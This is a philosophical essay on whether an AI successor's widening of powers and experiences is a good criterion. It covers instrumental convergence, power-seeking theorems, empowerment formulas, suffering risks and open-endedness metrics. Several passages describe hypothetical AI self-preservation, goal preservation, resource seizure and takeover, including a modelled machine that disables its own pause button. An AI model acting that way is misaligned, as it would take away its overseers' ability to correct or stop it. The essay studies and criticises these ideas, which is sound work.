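*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave it its standard form. Bostrom listed five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) repeats an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. It would do this to improve its chances of finding a proof, without any hostility toward people.

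One item on Bostrom's list, preserving one's own goals, conflicts with the expansion criterion rather than resembling it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions still pursue that goal, so it has a reason to keep its values as they are. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts a successor whose powers grow while its values stay fixed, and such a successor fails the strict reading of the criterion.

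Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rational agents need not protect their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. If they are right, a successor could let its values change without being irrational. But a successor that kept one goal forever and grew ever more powerful to pursue it would be just as rational.

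### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner and colleagues turned the vague idea of power into a definition. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and they represent a goal as a score for each state. An agent's power in a state *s* is then

> Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over many possible goals *R*, of [ V*_R(*s*) − *R*(*s*) ].

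V*_R(*s*) is the highest total score the agent could collect from *s* onwards if its goal were *R*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the score for the agent's current state, which it cannot control, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's score is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that someone has switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average score, ½. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the better of two random scores, which averages ⅔. With three states the average is ¾, and with *k* states it is *k*/(*k* + 1), so each further option adds less power than the one before.

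The theorems compare options by how often each is best when a goal's scores are reshuffled among the possible outcomes. For example, an agent might care only about where it ends up, which could be switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden. The scores 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these outcomes in six orders, and being switched off comes top in only two of them. With a hundred possible outcomes, it would come top in one order out of a hundred. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version. If one action leaves open at least everything that another does, allowing for a relabelling of states, then it is optimal for at least as many reshufflings of any goal. Since being switched off leaves nothing open, most goals in this sense favour avoiding it.

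The theorems cover some harmless ways of keeping options open. For example, an agent crossing a room that contains a vase will tend not to break it, because a broken vase closes off some future states. But Turner and colleagues also extrapolate from their results to conjecture, without proof, that the best policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

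### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues point out that real tasks are rarely like this and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They also show that seeking power is not always the best choice. In one small example, the state with more power (¾ against ⅔) takes longer to reach, and going straight to the other state is best for two-thirds of goals.

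Counting reshuffled goals also says little about any particular agent. Developers don't draw goals out of a hat, and an agent pursues the goal it has. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

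He thinks the leading arguments don't establish the third. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the law.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) makes a similar distinction between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he values the time it would take to become one more than the wealth. He asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were sampled at random from all possible desires, including desires about how it reaches its ends. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and hoard resources. Gallow finds that such agents have three modest biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and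 towards choices that offer more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival or resources as such. Two of the biases conflict for power-seeking plans. Seeking power opens up more choices, so more of the possible plans begin with it, but those plans also leave more to chance. In an online comment about one such case, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

These criticisms weaken the forecast that AI will seize control, but the objection to the expansion criterion still holds because it depends only on Thorstad's first claim. If power would help with a wide range of goals, a successor could expand its powers in the service of a worthless one. Gallow's milk-deliverer is also an unlikely successor. A system that decides how the future goes already has enormous power. People may have given it that power, but if the system took it, its goals probably gave it a reason to.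 So even if most possible agents are modest, those that take over are less likely to be.

Thorstad's *Dreamland* example shows a further problem with judging a successor by such a measure. Suppose engineers replace an AI's off state with a huge network of harmless states that the AI can never leave, each a slightly different way of counting sheep. By Turner and colleagues' theorems, most reshuffled goals now favour entering the network. To avoid this result, someone has to judge which differences between states matter, as with the shuffling successor's creatures.

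### Whose options?

Another measure comes from information theory. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined *empowerment* as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into the states that follow:

> 𝔈 = max I(*A*; *S′*), where I(*A*; *S′*) = H(*S′*) − H(*S′* | *A*).

*A* is the agent's action and *S′* is the later state. H(*S′*) is an observer's uncertainty about that state, in bits, before learning what the agent did, and H(*S′* | *A*) is the uncertainty left afterwards. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. Someone with four buttons, each of which opens a different door, has 2 bits of empowerment. If a fault makes every button open a random door, she has 0 bits, because she has no influence over which door opens.

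When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach in a chosen number of steps. The user has to choose this number, which Turner and colleagues consider a defect. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps changing with whether the number is odd or even.

The formula describes one agent, which matters as soon as there are two. Let A and B each be able to reach four cells of their own, so that each has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A can then do one of several things:

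| What A does | Cells A can reach | Cells B can reach | A's bits | B's bits | Sum of bits | Cells that somebody can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Takes three of B's cells | 7 | 1 | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 | 8 |
| Opens four new cells to both | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Takes three of B's cells and opens nine for itself | 16 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 17 |

When A takes three of B's cells, A's empowerment rises to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. B has one cell left, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 and it can no longer affect where it ends up. Their total empowerment falls from 4 bits to 2.81. If A instead opens four new cells to both, the total rises to 6. Both changes would count as improvements if we measured only A's empowerment.

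The last column is closest to the literal wording of the expansion criterion, which requires a wider range of powers to exist and doesn't mention who holds them. The theft in the second row doesn't lower that count, because somebody can still reach each of the same eight cells. The last row scores best, although A has nearly everything and B is helpless.

This partly explains how expanding powers differs from gathering resources. B's cells are like farmland, which A can gain only if B loses it. The cells that A opens to both are more like a skill, since someone who teaches a neighbour to read gives up time but can still read just as well. A successor that expanded powers mainly by discovering and teaching would differ from one that expanded them by seizing things, even if the two ended up equally powerful. But reading takes light, time and something to read, so people need resources again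 as soon as enough of them want to use what they have learned.

### Counting everyone's powers

The obvious reply is to count B's powers too. Some researchers have tried giving AI systems the aim of increasing other people's empowerment. Turner and colleagues cite work on games in which a computer player becomes an adversary if it minimises the human player's empowerment and helpful if it maximises it.

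Adding up everyone's bits isn't enough. In the last row of the table, the sum is 4, the same as at the start, so A's gains exactly make up for B's ruin. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed an objective that avoids this, developing an approach from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They first change what counts as one person's power. Instead of channel capacity, they use how well the person could attain each of many possible goals:

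> I = log₂ Σ *C*², summed over the possible goals,

where *C* is roughly the chance that the person attains the goal if she tries, with a discount for delay. The exponent 2 is their suggested setting, and it favours reliable options. Someone who can attain any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits, as before. But suppose she has two buttons, each of which tosses a coin between two outcomes of its own. Her empowerment is 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits, because she can't rely on getting any particular outcome.

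Their formula also accounts for people's mistakes. A machine that maximised a person's empowerment would offer her as many options as possible, but one following their formula would stop adding options once having more made her too likely to choose the wrong one.

They then combine the individual powers of all the humans concerned:

> P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over the people.

The number ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, P starts at 1 in the cell example. It falls to about −0.19 when A takes three of B's cells, and rises to 2 when A opens new cells to both. In the last row P is about −0.09, and as long as B has 0 bits, it would stay below zero however many cells A opened for itself.

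This is an improvement, but the formula measures only human power, not the machine's own. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the machine might inadvertently gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. In a simplified case they analysed, the machine would usually leave people a button to pause it, but for most settings it would disable the button to destroy it, because losing its help would permanently reduce human power. People could then be in the same position as those under Philip Pettit's kindly master, with a great many options but no way to dismiss the machine that provides them.

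If resources are limited and the number of people is fixed, the formula behaves well. Heitzig and Potham find that their machine would generally split a resource equally between two people, unless power rises very steeply with the amount each one holds. But a successor would also influence how many valuers exist. Suppose it has twelve cells to divide equally among as many holders as it likes, and that nobody shares a cell:

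| Holders | Cells each | Sum of bits | P, with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.17 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.34 | −0.42 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1.58 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | −3.58 |

A successor that maximised the sum would create four holders, and with a trillion times as many cells it would create a trillion times as many holders, still with three cells each. One that maximised P would aim for a single holder, because the formula counts every additional person with limited power as more disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham didn't intend this. They wrote the formula for a given set of humans, and they expect problems about population and about who counts as human in very large settings. A successor that expands the range of minds would face exactly those problems, and because a measure of power can't settle them, it would need a separate view about which valuers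 ought to exist.

### Powers that serve somebody's values

Another reply is that powers should count only when they serve valuing, meaning that some valuer holds or benefits from them and cares about what they make possible. This rules out unconscious machines, and also Dreamland as long as nobody cares which sheep comes next.

Distinguishing expanding powers from gathering resources requires an account of what it means for a power to serve a value. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning already depends on a similar account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If a power serves a value whenever it makes what someone values more likely, nearly every power qualifies, since more energy, for example, would help with almost anything anyone cares about. If the valuer must want to use the power, far fewer qualify, and a successor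 could increase the number by making its subjects want more things.

Gallow notices a related problem with defining power as the ability to pursue one's own ends. What counts as power then depends on the ends, so one being can gain power without another losing it. For example, a monk and a shipbuilder can both have all the power they want in the same small town. A successor with many kinds of subject could therefore satisfy a variety of modest ends with few resources. But nobody can tell whether powers have grown without first knowing what the valuers want, and humans may be unable to know this about a successor.

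The requirement also doesn't exclude a conscious paperclip maximiser that loves paperclips, because all its powers serve its own valuing. To reject it, we have to add a claim about value, either that powers should serve many valuers or that loving paperclips isn't worth much.

The requirement specifies which uses of resources count, but not how to divide resources when they run short. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gets so much more out of everything than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. A successor told to put powers where someone values them most could build such a being. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by capping how well anyone can attain a goal at 1. The cap protects people who want things mildly, but only by ignoring how strongly anyone wants anything.

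### Could care come from a body that can die?

Both replies impose concern for others from outside. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that it can grow out of an agent's concern for itself. Polani, one of the three who defined empowerment, is among them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent with a body is part of the world, so the world can damage it, and it drifts towards death unless it acts.
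2. It therefore needs a drive to keep itself going. Spinoza called such a drive *conatus*.
3. Over a long future, the best way to keep going is to keep many futures open and under control, which means having high empowerment. A dead agent has none.
4. Other agents can close off those futures or open new ones, and agents who cooperate can reach futures that none could reach alone.
5. So protecting others' ability to act becomes useful to the agent.
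6. Because it is part of the world, there is no fixed boundary around its self. Partners whose behaviour it can predict and rely on may come to count as part of what it is looking after.

The evidence is mixed. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a simulation in which an agent whose picture of the world included a pet's states gave up some of its own freedom of action to let the pet move about more, although nobody gave it a goal concerning the pet. In another experiment, two agents each had to keep their internal condition stable to survive. Agents didn't help when they could merely observe their partner's condition, only when the experimenters made the partner's distress part of the agent's own drive. That suggests care has to be built in and doesn't follow from having a vulnerable body.

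The fourth and fifth steps also depend on the partners being useful. In the cell example, suppose A and B can open four new cells together, but only if B keeps its own. Cooperating gives A eight cells and robbing B gives A seven, so A does better by protecting B. If A then learns to open the four cells alone, robbing B gives A eleven. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that treating empowerment as a zero-sum contest is "frequently maladaptive" because it leaves everyone more exposed to shocks. This is plausible among rough equals who can't foresee what help they will need, but much less so between a successor and the humans it has outgrown. Many American farmers were fond of their horses, but after tractors took over the work, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million by 1960.

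The sixth step would help if a successor kept regarding people as part of itself after it stopped needing them. But on this account, the self comes to include others because they are reliable and easy to coordinate with. A successor with this kind of care might therefore prefer docile humans. It might look after them well, as people look after their hands, without considering what the humans want.

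Giving machines a stake in their own survival is also risky, as Christov-Moore and colleagues concede, because an agent that wants to persist may resist being shut down. They think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. Their remedy looks riskier if Heylighen is right that the drives to survive and compete for resources come from self-maintenance, as values do, because a mortal body would then give a machine the motives that make instrumental convergence alarming.

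## Does a wider range of experience mean more possible suffering?

A conscious machine with a stake in its own survival would have something to dread, and other new capacities bring similar risks. Surgery that gives a deaf woman hearing lets her enjoy music, but it also lets her hear her child scream. Under the expansion criterion, a successor must keep widening the range of experiences, including the worst ones. If new capacities make both greater joy and worse suffering possible, a successor could meet the criterion while creating agonies that no animal has ever felt.

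The idea of pleasure doesn't require pain, so pleasure could in principle exist without it. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that the two tend to occur together unless someone deliberately separates them.

### How bad could new minds have it?

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider conscious minds that run on computers. They describe *super-beneficiaries*, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do, like Nozick's utility monster. A digital mind might be cheap to run, easy to copy and immune to boredom. It might also feel bliss that no human brain can produce.

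Most of these advantages could increase suffering just as well. A miserable mind can be copied as easily as a happy one. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, and perhaps millions. If a mind ran a million times faster and its keeper took an hour to notice its distress, that hour would feel to the mind like 114 years. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that if well-being consists in getting what one wants, a mind that only wants there to be at least fourteen stars is easy to satisfy. By the same reasoning, a mind that only wanted there to be fewer than fourteen would be just as easy to frustrate permanently.

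Shulman and Bostrom accept that misery beyond human experience may be possible. They suggest a compromise where super-beneficiaries get, for example, 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get the rest. By utilitarian standards, this would be almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and humans would still be immensely rich. They would also include measures against the "ultra-efficient production of disvalue", even if these leave humans somewhat worse off, since humanity can thrive without anyone creating superhumanly bad lives.

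### What widening does to the balance

A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is the risk of an event that would cause severe suffering on a vast scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define that scale as far more suffering than has occurred in Earth's whole history. A future can contain that much suffering and still seem very good on average. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, describes a hypothetical event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, but there are about 100 trillion times as many unhappy beings as humans who have ever lived.

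Whether such a future is good on balance depends on how we weigh suffering against happiness. Suppose experience ranges from −10, the worst agony, to +10, the greatest bliss, and that 99 per cent of minds live at +5 and 1 per cent at −10. The average is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 10 = 4.85. If a successor widens the range a hundredfold and each mind's experience scales with it, the 99 per cent live at +500, the 1 per cent live at −1,000, and the average rises to 485.

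Many people think agony counts for more than an equal amount of bliss. If it counts a hundred times as much, the first future scores 4.95 − 10 = −5.05, and the widened one scores −505. Proportional widening multiplies the score by a hundred without changing its sign, so it makes a bad future worse by the same factor that it makes a good one better.

Whether a future is good or bad overall depends on the *normative exchange rate*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's term for how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Both futures in the example contain 49.5 times as much happiness as suffering. Someone who thinks suffering counts for less than 49.5 times as much as happiness will call both good, and someone who thinks it counts for more will call both bad. So expansion alone can't make a future good, but it does make misjudging the future more serious.

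Nobody knows what the ratio of happiness to suffering will be in the future. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some notable effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, privately estimated it at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor think this is far too high. They expect more happiness than suffering, but mostly because of a few unlikely futures with enormous amounts of happiness, so the typical future could be much worse than the average.

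Sotala and Gloor define a "net suffering outcome" as one in which people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones. This definition doesn't account for how unhappy those lives are, so the example never counts as a net suffering outcome, however much the unlucky 1 per cent suffer.

The sign also stays fixed only if happiness and suffering trade off at the same rate at every depth of suffering, and many people would reject that. Sotala and Gloor discuss the view that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Suppose the same is true of any experience below −100. In the narrow range no mind falls that low, and the future is good if we count happiness and suffering equally above that threshold. After proportional widening, 1 per cent of minds are at −1,000 and no amount of happiness can outweigh their suffering, so the good future has become a terrible one.

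This doesn't require a sharp threshold. If a mind at −*d* counts as −*d*²/10, the weight given to suffering rises steadily with its depth. A mind at −10 still counts as −10, but one at −1,000 counts as −100,000, and the average falls from 4.85 to −505.

A defender of expansion could claim that as the range of experience widens, the best experiences gain moral weight faster than the worst. Mill thought some pleasures were better than any quantity of others, and Faggella's higher goods might be like that. If so, widening the range could turn a bad future into a good one. But the defender would have to hold that these goods can outweigh any new and worse forms of torture, which is much harder to accept than that they outweigh ordinary pleasures.

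### When the two ends move separately

A successor could also stretch one end of the range and leave the other alone, or move the whole range upwards:

| What the successor does | 99% of minds | 1% of minds | Average, equal weights | Average, suffering counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +5 | −10 | 4.85 | −5.05 |
| Stretches both ends a hundredfold | +500 | −1,000 | 485 | −505 |
| Stretches only the top | +500 | −10 | 494.9 | 485 |
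| Stretches only the bottom | +5 | −1,000 | −5.05 | −995.05 |
| Raises every mind by 11 | +16 | +1 | 15.85 | 15.85 |

It matters a great deal which end of the range of experience is likely to extend further. If only the best experiences get better, the future is good even by the standards of someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness. If only the worst get worse, the future is bad even without that extra weight.

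Evolution seems to have made the worst experiences more intense than the best ones. Shulman and Bostrom explain that an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire. No single meal matters as much, because starving takes weeks, and neither does any single mating. Natural selection therefore favored overwhelming pains more strongly than overwhelming pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom draw a hopeful conclusion, that designers who weren't selecting for reproduction could make pleasures as intense as the worst torments. But a successor might let new minds evolve, since that is an obvious way to get kinds of mind nobody would have thought of, and those minds would then probably have the same lopsided range. Sotala and Gloor warn that even an AI that simulated the history of life for scientific purposes could repeat the suffering of wild animals.

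Minds built for work may not do better. Bostrom points out that anxious minds might get more done than happy ones. Robin Hanson expects copies of human brains to be happy despite working nearly all the time, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

They also describe how negative emotions could exist without positive ones. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, whereas joy prompts play, through which people build skills and friendships. A successor that ran its workers as a command economy might want the specific responses but have no use for workers who build up resources of their own. It could end up with vast numbers of minds that feel fear but never joy.

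An optimist can answer that efficiency often reduces suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite Ben West's argument that people who cause suffering are usually lazy, not evil. They keep animals in factory farms because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. This seems right, but it means the animals' welfare depends on the price of the alternative. Similarly, a successor that cared only about performance would get rid of suffering only if something else worked better.

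Valuing expansion could increase the risk of suffering by giving the successor a reason to hurry. Sotala and Gloor imagine a utilitarian superintelligence that believes Bostrom's estimate that we lose 10¹⁴ potential lives for every second we delay settling space. It might send out robots that suffer, because designing robots that don't would take longer. A successor that put expansion first would have a similar reason not to wait.

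All of these are incidental s-risks, which DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes as side effects of pursuing some large goal. The guide also lists agential s-risks, in which someone causes suffering on purpose. Cruel inventors are one example. Extortion is another, since an agent can threaten to torture minds unless a more compassionate rival gives way. If worse suffering is possible, that agent can make worse threats.

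### The case for a moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious, so trying to build one would break the ban.

Metzinger fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a huge increase in experiences that their subjects would avoid if they could. He thinks one such explosion has already happened on Earth, when animals evolved complex nervous systems. His case against risking a second goes like this:

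1. Nobody should risk a dramatic and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons.
2. Artificial consciousness might cause one, because conscious machines could come to outnumber humans by far.
3. We have no good theory of consciousness, and no account of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware, so we can't calculate the risk.
4. It is unethical to run a risk of this size that nobody can calculate.

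The argument doesn't depend on the 2050 date, because Metzinger also wants a research programme on suffering during the ban, and its results could lead to the ban ending early or being extended. Nobody has shown that any AI system today is conscious, and the main scientific theories of consciousness disagree about what would show that one is.

Metzinger considers the issue urgent partly because he expects developers to have a commercial incentive to build AI systems that can suffer, if suffering makes them learn faster across many kinds of task. Suffering strongly motivates learning because a creature that can't switch it off has to keep looking for ways to avoid it.

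He also distinguishes suffering that starts in the body from *high-level suffering*, which comes from frustrated abstract or social preferences. A machine that had come to respect itself might suffer if it learned that its makers saw it as a replaceable tool. This is a particular problem for the expansion criterion, because new values can bring new suffering even if nobody adds new sensations. Metzinger adds that such a machine might conclude that it owed humans nothing, because they had shown it no respect.

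*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound and says it rests on a category error. It reads him as predicting that conscious artefacts would cause an explosion of human-like suffering. But his argument needs only the risk of an explosion, and he thinks machine pain might be so unlike ours that we couldn't imagine it.

A more serious objection concerns Metzinger's assumption that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Without that assumption, an advocate of expansion can point out that the ban might also prevent happiness, in an amount nobody can calculate. Defenders of the ban can answer, much as Korsgaard would, that nobody exists to miss that happiness. But this answer persuades only people who think that failing to create good lives is no loss. The choice also involves trade-offs between dangers. Knutsson (2025),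 in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, considers suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value together partly because reducing one of these risks can increase another.

Metzinger admits that the research programme might have to produce suffering in a machine for the first time in order to find out what suffering is, and that the results could help malicious people cause it.

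### Could designers leave suffering out?

Metzinger proposes four conditions that any being must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it can experience a state as its own.
- Some of its states have negative value for it, so that it wants them to end.
- It can't experience those states as mere representations. They seem simply real, and it can't step back from them.

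If Metzinger is right, blocking any one of these conditions prevents suffering. The most interesting one to block is the last. A machine might register that its battery is failing and act to save itself, while experiencing the alarm only as a signal in a model, somewhat as a pilot reads a warning light. Metzinger cites Agarwal and Edelman, who think a system might keep its self-model and its avoidance of harm in this way, but would have to do more computation. That is a serious drawback, because competition between developers, or between successors, would tend to eliminate systems that need more computation and perform no better.

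The British philosopher David Pearce proposed a different method in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). He would raise all levels of well-being above zero but keep differences between them, which he calls "gradients of bliss". A burnt hand would then feel less pleasant than an unburnt one, and the difference would still be a reason to pull it away from the heat. The last row of the table shows this method, with every mind gaining 11 points. Nobody is below zero, so the exchange rate no longer matters. The range is still 20 points wide, and a successor could keep extending it upwards.

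There is some evidence that this could work. Raising every reward equally can leave a learner's best behaviour unchanged, which was the result that told against Goertzel's view of punishment. That is encouraging, though we can't tell from it whether the low points would hurt. In 2019 doctors described a Scottish woman who feels almost no pain or anxiety and has lived a long and cheerful life, but she sometimes notices a burn only when she smells it. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) considers whether a system could fulfil the function of pain without suffering, but raises doubts about it.

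Whether Pearce's minds would be free of suffering also depends on what suffering is. Sotala and Gloor describe a view, with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, that happiness is the absence of suffering and that craving more pleasure is a form of suffering. On this view, a mind that fell from +16 to +1 and longed to go back would be suffering, even though its score stayed positive. Pearce's method would then also have to remove the longing, and it isn't clear what would still motivate such a mind.

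### A floor and an open ceiling

These proposals suggest two ways to restrict the expansion criterion. A successor could have to widen only the upper part of the range, or it could have to put safeguards in place before it makes any new kind of mind. Combined, they give something like this:

> A successor must keep widening the range of good experiences. It may create a new kind of mind only if it has strong evidence that the mind's experiences can't get worse than a set limit.

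This version rules out the inventor of tortures without listing what is good. Music, friendship and things nobody has thought of could all lie above the floor. It does assume that suffering is bad everywhere and always, which not everyone accepts. Nietzsche thought the discipline of great suffering had produced everything that raised humanity up. Still, far more people agree that agony is bad than agree on any list of goods, so a successor that keeps the floor fixed is less likely to preserve a mistake than one that keeps a list of goods fixed. The Center on Long-Term Risk also argues that steering away from very bad futures is probably easier than hitting the small target of an excellent one.

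Deciding where to put the floor is harder. A floor at zero would exclude every mind that could grieve, and probably every mind that could love anyone it might lose. A lower floor would allow grief, but someone would then have to decide how much is too much, and for how long. One way to make this easier is to require that a mind can always leave a state it finds unbearable. Inflicting frostbite on someone would be monstrous, but mountaineers put up with it, partly because they chose to climb and can usually turn back. Still, being able to leave isn't enough by itself, because a mind can want something that makes it worse off, such as an addictive drug.

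Defining the upper limit of experience also requires a judgement. If "upper" means only "more pleasant", the happiness successor could pass the test by making the same bliss a little more intense every century. Excluding it means requiring new *kinds* of good experience, which again raises the question of which differences matter.

The demand for evidence may be the strictest part of the restricted criterion. People can judge a new child's prospects reasonably well because billions of children came before. Nobody has comparable evidence about a mind with unfamiliar senses and concerns, and the evidence gets weaker as the mind gets stranger. Until somebody has a good theory of suffering, the criterion would therefore allow new minds similar to those we understand and forbid the very different ones that Faggella most hopes for. A successor that understood consciousness better than we do could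 create stranger minds and still meet the criterion, but humans would have to trust its account of what those minds felt.

The restriction also covers only the minds that a successor itself creates. Sotala and Gloor warn that rivals of an AI that aims to reduce suffering would have a reason to create suffering to coerce it. A successor that merely refused to create suffering minds would be harder to blackmail, but it could also stand by while its neighbours created them.

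## Can research on open-endedness supply a measure?

Even with a limit on suffering, the expansion criterion still requires someone to check whether a successor is widening what can be done, felt and valued. Researchers in artificial life and machine learning have worked on a similar question for more than thirty years and have produced formulas. If we could use one of these formulas to distinguish an inventive successor from one that only rearranges what already exists, we would no longer need a separate judgement about which differences matter.

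### From artificial worlds to machine learning

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems. Its researchers build small simulated worlds in which programs copy themselves with errors and compete, hoping to see complexity take off as it did on Earth. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, report that these simulated creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, but did little else of interest. They compare evolution on Earth to a single run of a single algorithm that invented all of nature and still hasn't stopped after several billion years. They use "open-ended" to describe this continuing invention, which the simulated worlds lack.

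Part of the trouble is that ordinary evolutionary algorithms keep whichever candidates do best at a set task, so a first step towards wings dies out if it doesn't yet help with the task. Stanley and Lehman's *novelty search* ignores the task and keeps the candidates that behave least like earlier ones. On simulated two-legged robots, it produced better walkers on average than selecting for walking did. That is good evidence for novelty as a means, since the researchers valued it for the walking it produced.

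In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) generalise the idea to *open-ended search*, which could use any method and might design anything from a neural network to an AGI. The field has no agreed definition of open-endedness. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), some conceptions are based on variety and others on complexity.

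### Counting what lasts

In 1992 Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed *evolutionary activity statistics*, which start from the thought that a useful innovation sticks around. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the kinds of thing to track, such as species or genes.
2. Give each kind *i* a counter, *aᵢ*, and add to it for as long as the kind survives. Some versions add 1 per generation, while others add the size of the population.
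3. Run a "shadow" of the system in which survival is random. It shows how high the counters climb by luck, so that luck can be discounted.
4. Let *D* be the number of kinds present now, and compute

> mean cumulative activity = (1/*D*) Σ *aᵢ*, over all kinds present
>
> new activity = (1/*D*) Σ *aᵢ*, over the kinds that have only just outlasted what luck would explain

Suppose three species have survived for 50, 8 and 2 generations, and luck alone rarely keeps a species going for more than 6. The mean cumulative activity is 60/3 = 20. Only the second species has recently passed 6 generations, so the new activity is 8/3, or about 2.7.

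In *Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard used diversity and these two statistics to sort systems into three classes: those with no activity, bounded activity and unbounded activity. Activity is unbounded if new activity keeps appearing and the total of all the counters grows without limit. The fossil record of the past 540 million years met this standard, but Echo, a simulated world by the computer scientist John Holland, did not.

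Other worlds soon passed the test. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models, the last of which showed unbounded activity. He called this success "underwhelming" and concluded that there must be more to open-endedness. Stanley and colleagues make a similar point about Geb, a world that passed the test but visibly fell far short of nature. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still defends the test as the best available, but points out that it doesn't distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from mere recombinations.

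The result also depends on what we track. In *Exploring the Dynamics of Adaptation with Evolutionary Activity Plots*, Bullock and Bedau (2006) explain that the analyst must choose a class of elements and a rule for when elements seen at different times are the same. If we count devotees of 4,017 and devotees of 4,018 as two kinds, and the shuffling successor keeps every kind alive, its activity is unbounded. But if we count them as one kind, its new activity soon falls to zero.

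The MODES toolbox, which Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, gives a system four scores rather than classifying it as open-ended or not. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes the scores as estimates of how much evolutionary "space" the system still has available. The toolbox first discards lineages that soon die out. *Change* counts kinds that were absent at the last check, and *novelty* counts kinds that have never appeared before. *Complexity* is the amount of useful information in the most complex kind, and *ecology* measures how evenly the population divides among kinds. For example, a population split equally among four kinds scores 2 bits on ecology, and a population of one kind scores 0.

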